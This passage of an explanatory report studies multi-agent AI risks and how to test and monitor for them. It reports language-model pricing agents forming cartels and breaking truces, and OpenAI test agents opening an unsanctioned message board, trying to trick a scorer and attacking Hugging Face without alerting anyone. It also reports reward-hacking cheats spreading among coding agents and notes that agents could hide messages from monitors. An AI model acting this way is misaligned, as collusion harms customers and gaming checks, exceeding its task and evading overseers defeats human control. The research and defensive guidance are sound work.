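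**Independent votes** keep one misled agent from persuading the rest. Becker and colleagues found that when one of three agents had read a false passage, debate was never significantly better than a vote on separate answers, and it was 7 to 12 points worse on moral questions. When two or three had read it, debate was better by up to 24 points in some cases. In the hiring example, the agents would vote unanimously for the wrong candidate if they voted before exchanging facts. They should therefore exchange facts first and then vote without seeing one another's choices.

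A hiring team could combine all four remedies by having each agent list its relevant facts and their sources before anyone names a candidate, and by giving more weight to agents whose past reports proved accurate. None of these experiments tested the full combination against a liar. A builder can run that test by giving one agent a decisive true fact in some trials and a decisive false one in others. A change to the procedure improves the team's judgement if the team uses the true fact more often without accepting the false one more often.

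## Keeping competing agents from colluding

Sharing information usually helps a team make better decisions, but among rival sellers it may raise the prices customers pay. Blocking the sellers' messages isn't enough to prevent this, because sellers that can see one another's prices can keep them high without communicating.

### How prices stay high without a message

Suppose n sellers sell the same product, have the same costs, and set their prices simultaneously each round. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied at the lowest price split the customers equally. Let π be a monopolist's profit per round. If all sellers charge the monopoly price, each earns π/n. If one of them charges slightly less, it takes every customer and earns almost π.

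In a single round, the sellers would therefore undercut one another until prices fell to cost and nobody made a profit. In a repeated game, they can punish undercutting. Suppose each seller charges the monopoly price as long as everyone else has done so, and charges cost for good once anyone has undercut. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller gives to next round's profit compared with this round's. Keeping to the high price is then worth

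π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = (π/n)/(1 − δ).

Undercutting is worth almost π now and nothing afterwards. A seller has no reason to undercut if

(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three sellers can sustain collusion only if δ, the value they place on a dollar next round relative to a dollar now, is at least two thirds. With eight sellers, δ must be at least 0.875. If the monopoly profit is $120 a round, each of three sellers can earn $40 every round by colluding or $120 once by undercutting the others. These are worth the same when δ is two thirds.

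Sellers that change their prices frequently can easily meet this condition, because a dollar tomorrow is worth almost as much as a dollar today. At an interest rate of 5% a year, δ for daily prices is about 0.99987, which is high enough for more than 7,000 sellers. In practice δ is lower, since it also reflects the chance that the arrangement will end, for example because the product is discontinued. The threat of punishment fails if every seller knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a price cut made in that round, so every seller will cut its price then. Sellers therefore have nothing to lose by cutting prices in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

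High prices can last under this condition, but sellers won't necessarily arrive at them. Pricing at cost in every round is also an equilibrium, and so are many prices in between. The sellers therefore face a coordination problem, because they need to expect the same price and the same response to a price cut. Messages make this much easier, but watching each other's prices may be enough.

### Programs that learned to charge more

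Calvano and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would learn to collude on their own. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of the profit from each. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that these programs learned to charge more than competing sellers would. They punished a price cut by lowering their own prices for several rounds, and the punishment gradually faded.

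Fish and colleagues then ran a similar market with language models, in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave itself notes for the next round. The researchers told the agents to maximize long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or say that the rival was a program. The two products differed slightly, so the cheaper seller didn't take every customer. Each unit cost 1 to supply. Competing sellers would have charged 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92.

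Small changes in wording had a large effect. A cautious version of the instructions included a warning not to "take actions which undermine profitability". Another included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. A seller could write either one without intending collusion. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the cautious one led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with the cautious instructions also said in all 20 trials that lower prices sell more, so the wording changed what they emphasized rather than what information they had.

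The cautious agents wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose its price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both effects were small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

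In other respects, the agents did not behave like the sellers in the repeated game. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, a cautious agent cut its own by an average of only about 0.01 in the next round. Fish and colleagues also told some agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which amounts to lowering δ and should make high prices harder to sustain. These agents charged 1.685 on average, compared with 1.689 for agents with otherwise similar instructions, and their notes were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The equation shows when collusion would be profitable, but it doesn't predict what a particular language model will do.

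Models newer than GPT-4 have shown the same tendency. In February 2026, agents running on GPT-5.2 with the cautious instructions charged 1.79 on average. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Agents with the cautious wording again charged more than competing sellers would, while those with the other wording charged slightly less. Builders therefore need to test the exact model and instructions they plan to use. Asking the model is no substitute for testing. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it assured them that it would not.

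### From matching prices to open cartels

In 2026, Anthropic ran pricing trials with three to eight agents, each trying to maximize its own profit and paying a wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By the third round, the agents had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny using a public board of listings.

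In the trials with a private channel, the agents wrote down what they were agreeing to, which is clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price, just above 10, and copies of one model tend to choose alike. The important figure is how far above cost the agents' prices settled, which Anthropic's account doesn't include.

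In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine business at the same location as its rivals. The agents buy stock, set prices and can email each other. The news site Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices, and the website Claude World added that the model recruited all three of its rivals.

According to goelh's *Anthropic Deleted Something From Opus 4.8. That Deletion Is the Whole Story*, Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 to be better at business tasks and harder for hostile agents to exploit, but left this training out of Opus 4.8 after finding that it had also made the model dishonest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and no longer used their deceptive tactics, but also performed worse in the simulation. Since Opus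 4.8 still formed some cartels, the deleted training can't be the only cause of collusion. Other differences between the models may explain part of the improvement.

Later models colluded again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

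Cartels in the Arena often broke down. In a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Agents may break agreements because the contest lasts only one simulated year, and in a repeated game the threat of later punishment weakens as the end approaches.

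Customers can benefit when competing agents break their agreements with each other. An agent that always kept its word would be a more reliable member of a cartel, so training agents to be honest won't by itself prevent collusion. Teaching them the law won't either. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar schemes, including proposals to divide up products or set minimum prices.

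### Whether laboratory collusion carries over to real markets

Critics of the early experiments doubted that firms would use such programs. Fish and colleagues cite den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), among others, for two objections: Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit the trained programs. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) mentions a third objection, from Abada and Lambin (2023), who argue that some apparent collusion may come from programs that haven't explored enough prices. If so, a better program might find that undercutting is profitable.

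Language models largely overcome the first objection because they can set prices without special training. The objection about exploitation still partly holds. When Fish and colleagues paired a cautious agent with one that had the price-cutting instructions, the second agent charged less and earned more. A firm that noticed this might change its instructions. But both agents still charged more than the competitive price, so exploitation did not restore full competition.

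The experiments also use very simple markets, usually with two sellers that see each other's prices immediately. Prices stayed high when Fish and colleagues made demand vary at random or gave one firm a better product, but they acknowledge that their market leaves out many complexities of real ones. A real seller may face new competitors, customers who negotiate and costs that its rivals don't share.

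Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. The rise in margins at German petrol stations with pricing algorithms began before firms could have used today's language models. Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026) found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may have colluded or just learned more about what customers would pay.

The critics are right that a laboratory market can't show how much more real customers will pay. But their objections don't mean the risk of collusion is negligible, especially with language models that can already set prices and email competitors. A company can at least test its own agents in a simulated market before letting them set real prices.

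### Changing the market

A marketplace can make collusion less attractive by adding sellers. In the repeated game, going from two sellers to three raises the minimum δ for collusion from 0.5 to 0.67. Garra tested this with a third seller that chose random prices close to the old competitive price, and compared it with two other remedies. The table shows where average prices ended up, with 0 as the competitive price and 1 as the monopoly price. Each figure comes from seven runs with DeepSeek-V3.1.

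| Remedy | Cautious wording | Price-cutting wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Damages for high prices | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The third seller had the largest effect, probably in part because it set its prices at random, so the others couldn't recruit or discourage it. But it also took customers from the other two, which would lower prices even if they weren't colluding. Driving prices below the competitive level isn't a sensible goal, since sellers might leave the market. A regulator also can't easily create a real competitor.

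A marketplace can also limit what sellers see. If the others take k rounds to notice a price cut, the seller that made it earns almost π in each of those rounds. The condition for keeping prices high becomes

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With three sellers and a delay of five rounds, the minimum δ for collusion rises from 0.67 to 0.92, which may still be too low to deter patient sellers. If prices change daily, the delay has to exceed 40 days before undercutting is profitable at a δ of 0.99, and it has to be about eight years at a δ of 0.99987.

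Hiding prices completely might work better, because a seller that sees only its own sales can't easily tell a rival's price cut from a fall in demand. But customers need to see prices, and a seller's agent can pose as a customer. None of these experiments hid prices, so the effect on language-model agents is uncertain.

An online marketplace can also reward price cuts by showing cheaper offers first. Unlike hiding prices, this leaves customers fully informed. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied how marketplace design could reduce the harm from Q-learning sellers.

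### Penalties

Garra's damages reduced a seller's profit by an amount that grew with how far and how long its prices had been above the competitive level. The agents saw only their lower profits, not the formula. This remedy follows work by the economist Joseph Harrington (2005), who found that damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a lasting cartel settles on, while fixed fines alone don't change it.

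Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested public rules with sanctions in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In an earlier study of such markets, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms with two products to sell divided the market, each concentrating on one product and leaving most of the other to its rival.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied markets with two firms each, using six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared markets with no rules, markets where the agents' instructions banned collusion, and markets where a program enforced rules.

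| Result over 90 runs | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforcement program checked the firms' public output for suspicious patterns, such as one firm dominating each product. It first issued a warning. For repeated violations, it fined a firm 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and then temporarily suspended the firm. A firm could reduce its fines by returning to competitive behaviour. Before each decision, both firms received a notice explaining their current status and how to improve it.

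The rules rest on a simple calculation. If p is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the cost of the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion, then collusion doesn't pay when

pS ≥ Δπ.

If collusion adds $100 of profit and the chance of a sanction is 20%, the sanction has to cost at least $500 to offset that profit on average. A written ban without enforcement imposes no such cost. With GPT-5 Mini, there was slightly more collusion under such a ban than with no rules.

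The drop in severe collusion is large and occurred with every combination of models, but it may overstate the benefit to customers. The program imposed 427 fines, which account for some of the fall in profit. It also punished mostly the same patterns the researchers used to measure collusion. Agents may have learned to avoid those patterns without competing fully, and comparing the prices customers paid would help show whether they did. The test also had at most two firms in any market and no direct messages between them.

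### Auditing agents and telling collusion from cooperation

Enforcement depends on finding collusion. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company can audit a pricing agent by examining its instructions, messages and prices. It can also return the agent to an earlier state, change one thing and see whether its price changes, which it couldn't do with a human manager.

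Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, audited 19 models on tasks where a whole team was supposed to cooperate, such as assigning software work or transferring hospital patients. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude. The audit then measured two things:

- **Messages.** Another language model rated the conversations for signs of collusion from 0 to 5.
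- **Actions.** For each agent, the researchers calculated how much more reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if it missed out on less than the other agents did.

The private channel raised the average message rating by 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no reliable effect on the agents' actions. Eleven of the 19 models gained some advantage, close to the half expected by chance. When the researchers told the two agents to maximize their joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. GPT-4.1 mini gained a significant advantage without such instructions in a larger trial, but the researchers chose it because it had already shown a large effect.

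An audit of messages alone can therefore lead to false accusations against agents that only talk about colluding, or that are cooperating normally. In one private channel, for example, an agent claimed a task that suited its skills, suggested another for its partner and wrote, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" That would be good advice in most teams. Checking only actions, however, can miss a plan that agents failed to carry out but might complete next time.

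People also find the distinction difficult. Three people rated 36 of the conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.76 on whether collusion had occurred and 0.51 on whether agents had tried to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. The language model agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual person did.

The same behaviour can be useful in one setting and harmful in another. Two delivery agents from one company can save fuel by each taking half of a city. If two rival sellers divide the city in the same way, each customer has only one seller to buy from. The same behaviour can also have different causes. Several shops may raise their prices on the same day because they have formed a cartel or because their supplier raised its prices. To identify collusion, an auditor has to know whether the agents were supposed to act separately, and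 compare what they did with what they would have done alone. In a real market, that comparison requires estimates of costs and demand that the auditor may not have.

Language models can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so a log that looks harmless may still contain hidden communication. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against independent information both reduced collusion. They also recommend monitoring agents with unusual power more closely. In the hospital task, pairs achieved their hidden goals more reliably when one agent controlled the shared resources. The equivalent in a market would be an agent that sells its own products and decides which offers customers see first.

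## Detecting communication and imitation that nobody asked for

An auditor can read a private channel only after learning that it exists. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart created their own channel, and hundreds of them used it to organize an attack on another company.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It switched off some of the safeguards its products have and launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and isolated environment. But the agents could all reach one internal service, which supplied software packages. On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used this service to leave a message asking for help. Over 50 others joined in within a few hours.

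Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They report, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew which model was responsible, describes a swarm that left more than 17,000 recorded events. The company discovered the intrusion by linking separate warning signs.

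#### Motives

OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, so they wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them anyway. They hoped that Hugging Face's servers would reveal how the scorer worked. An AI model reviewed the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and judged that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely.

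Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI says in its later technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

#### Group effects

When the attack accelerated on 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A single agent handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person. None did, though some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

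The agents also developed conventions. One agent created a folder as a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea and told others how to leave messages in its folder. The practice gradually spread.

The 90% figure doesn't prove that contact turned well-behaved agents into attackers. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

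#### Earlier signs

The agents had begun leaving messages during training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalized from this to unofficial channels. An agent would leave a note in shared storage, often as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. In May, agents were already using the package service to ask each other for missing files.

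OpenAI had several chances to notice. An internal team saw some of the messages in late May. In June, responders to a security alert found that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after it failed under heavy use. Testing resumed two days later, and the day after that the agents had a new message board.

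### Models that communicate without being told to

One incident can't show how common this behaviour is or what encourages it. Eichhorn and colleagues studied both questions with 13 models. In each run, five copies of a model had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. An agent could try a limited number of inputs on each function and then had to write a program that predicted the output for new ones. Its score for each function was

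1/(1 + MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared error of its predictions. A perfect program scores 1, and one that always answers zero scores about 0.5.

Each agent had a private workspace, and its score depended only on its own programs. In some runs, the instructions included one extra sentence saying that a shared message board was available. The instructions didn't mention other agents or tell the agent to use the board. In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions, and each agent could try eight inputs per function. By pooling their results, they could have up to 40 observations of each function instead of eight.

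| Model | Messages per run | Score without the board | Change with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.4 | 0.679 | +0.104 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.5 | 0.629 | +0.314 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27.7 | 0.652 | +0.113 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 0.583 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.1 | 0.582 | +0.023 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6.9 | 0.600 | +0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.617 | +0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.6 | 0.615 | −0.006 |
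| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.1 | 0.502 | +0.019 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0.577 | +0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0.527 | −0.021 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 0.504 | +0.010 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 0.443 | +0.014 |

Argon's score rose from 0.629 to 0.943, equivalent to reducing the mean squared error from about 0.59 to 0.06. Models that did better alone generally posted more, but ability doesn't fully explain how much they posted. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra had almost the same score without the board, yet Opus posted nothing.

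The number of messages doesn't explain the gains either, since Astra posted more than Argon but gained a third as much. In one run, Argon agents asked each other to save their tries until the first results were in, and then divided up the remaining inputs. Astra agents with the same functions didn't share results until they had used seven of their eight tries. Most Fable agents checked an empty board, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end, too late to help anyone.

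#### Scarce data and shared tasks

People tend to learn more from others when learning alone is hard and when others face the same problem. To test whether agents do the same, Eichhorn and colleagues gave five of the models between four and 32 tries per function, and varied whether the agents had all, half or none of their functions in common.

All four models that posted anything posted more, on average, when the agents had functions in common, although the effect was statistically clear only for Astra and, at some numbers of tries, for Sol. With 16 tries, Sol agents wrote about 3.5 messages per run before they first read one, whether or not they shared functions. After that, they wrote another 7.7 if they shared no functions and another 31.8 if they shared all eight. They apparently kept writing because the replies were useful.

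Scarce data had a less consistent effect. Terra and Fable posted more when they had fewer tries, but Sol and Astra posted most with eight or 16. With four tries, Sol and Astra agents often asked for general advice and rarely noticed that they were working on the same functions. With 32, some agents decided they had enough data of their own, and the benefit of the board largely disappeared.

#### A note in a shared folder

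Eichhorn and colleagues then removed the board and its tools. They left a shared folder containing one note, in which a fictitious agent asked others to post their data. The instructions didn't mention the folder or any other agents, but they told each agent to explore its whole workspace. With four or eight tries, Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every run. Terra agents wrote fewer, and Fable agents rarely wrote any. Luna agents wrote none in 30 runs, although 149 of the 150 came across the note. Some Fable agents dismissed the request as irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy.

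When the folder was empty, no agent tried to contact another. The experiment therefore shows that some models readily answer a message, but not that they would send the first one. OpenAI's account of its training runs suggests that an exchange could start without a planted note if one agent leaves a reminder for itself and the next agent mistakes it for a message.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages, by seeing each other's work. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and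 to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code aimed at the faulty test in order to pass it.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw.

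| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In this study, a single example changed most agents' behaviour, whereas a committed minority usually has to reach a certain size before it can overturn a convention. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the overall figures mostly reflect that model's behaviour.

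In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Most of this cheating came from a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, rather than from being in a team. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

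#### Rejection and warnings

Labelling a cheat as rejected made agents less likely to copy it, but most still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code cheated. A likely reason is that although the rejection showed that the cheat wasn't allowed, agents could still see code that passed the faulty test.

Warnings from honest teammates helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% if it was already labelled as accepted. Repeating the warning also helped. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

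The habit of cheating could carry over to another problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. The gap narrowed to 39% against 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

#### Larger networks

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and none of the code had a label. Without warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share at 12%. However, in the networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so one cheater doesn't always lead others to cheat.

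### Why some bad behaviour spreads and some dies out

Whether a cheat spreads depends partly on how much honest work competes with it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, model a chain in which each agent reads k earlier programs that passed the tests. Let x be the share of those programs that are cheats, θ the chance that an agent copies a cheat when it sees one, and u the chance that an agent passes honestly. While cheats are rare, about kx of the agents see one, so kxθ of them produce another. Honest passes make up about u. The share of cheats among the programs that the next agents read is therefore roughly

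x × kθ/u.

Cheating grows if kθ/u is greater than 1. Suppose each agent reads five programs (k = 5) and copies a cheat 10% of the time (θ = 0.1). If 80% of agents can pass honestly (u = 0.8), kθ/u is 0.63 and cheating dies out. If only 30% can, it is 1.67 and the share of cheats grows by about two thirds at each step. Hu and colleagues found that cheating persisted in several chains on hard tasks after the original cheater had left. In Vaid's experiments, honest code could never pass the faulty test, so every accepted program was a cheat. The OpenAI agents given impossible tasks were in a similar position.

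The chance of copying varies greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.7 produced cheats 85% of the time after being shown ten programs from an agent that had learned to cheat, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5 and less than 1% for GPT-5.5. Vaid found nearly the opposite. Several OpenAI models copied, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The studies used different models and cheats, so neither result shows that one company's models are generally safe.

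Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, put one agent with a mission to spread a belief into a team of six working on a coding project. Harmful beliefs, such as the idea that AI should dominate people, spread less well than fairly harmless ones, such as a love of whales. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the idea of AI dominance completely. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread.

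The most likely explanation for the difference is that a cheat helps an agent with the job it already has. A belief about whales doesn't help with a coding task, so the messages have to make the agent care about something new. In Vaid's teams, nobody had to argue for the cheat, and the acceptance label made it look approved. This may also be why written instructions gave less protection there. Every agent had a rule against cheating, and telling GPT-4.1 agents that the record was only for information reduced cheating from 86% to 80%. Neither study varied how useful the behaviour was while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation has not been tested directly.

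### Why tests of single agents miss these problems

Testing one agent alone usually leaves out the things that would change its behaviour, such as seeing a teammate's cheating accepted or reading a note from another agent. It is also a poor guide to how failures cluster. If each of 1,000 agents had an independent 2% chance of cheating, about 20 would cheat, and more than 35 would be very unlikely. But if agents copy each other, those 20 could lead many more to cheat.

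Some harmful work also looks harmless in any one agent's log. Anderson describes a hacking group that got past safeguards by splitting an espionage campaign into innocent-looking jobs for separate Claude agents, because the safeguards checked each job on its own. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents built on each other's discoveries. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved the same results, even if it had run for a long time.

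### What to test

A builder can find out what contact does by giving the same model the same tasks under several conditions.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | How often it misbehaves without any influence |
| Several agents with no contact | Whether running side by side changes anything |
| A shared place that starts empty | Whether agents start communicating |
| A shared place with a harmless request | Whether agents answer |
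| A record of honest work | The effect of seeing teammates' work |
| The same record with an accepted cheat | Whether agents copy it |

The instructions have to be identical across conditions except for the intended difference, because the effect of one added sentence can be mistaken for a group effect. Some tasks should be impossible, and agents should have an honest way to stop working on them.

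The builder should also count groups instead of agents, because agents that influence each other are not independent observations. If none of 30 groups misbehaves, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be almost 10% of groups, however many agents each group contains.

### What to watch

Message volume is a useful first measure, and any messages are a warning if agents are supposed to work separately. But what agents say can change while the volume stays the same. OpenAI found that during one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant while serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The builder should therefore sample the content of messages. The builder should also record who reads each message as well as who writes it, because messages that nobody reads, such as Fable's summaries, can't influence anyone.

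Shared storage needs the same attention, because agents can communicate through any place that one can write to and another can read. The builder can list all such places, remove the ones that agents don't need and check the rest for text unrelated to what each place is for. Giving each agent its own storage is safer when the agents have no reason to share.

A sudden change in many agents at once is another sign, even if nobody has found a channel between them. The cause may be harmless, such as a broken tool that affects them all, or it may be something they can all see, as when sellers match public prices. Checking whether the change appears first in agents that had read a particular file or message helps to separate these cases. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from another family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor.

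Some responses can limit the spread before anyone knows its full extent. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. A cheat already in the record should probably be removed, although Vaid didn't test this. Agents also need a simple way to report a problem to a person, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack saw no way to do so.

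OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor detects signs of serious misconduct in an agent's reasoning or actions. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its new monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it made this estimate after learning what to look for. The pause rule may matter more than the monitor, because in June the responders found the message board but the test continued.
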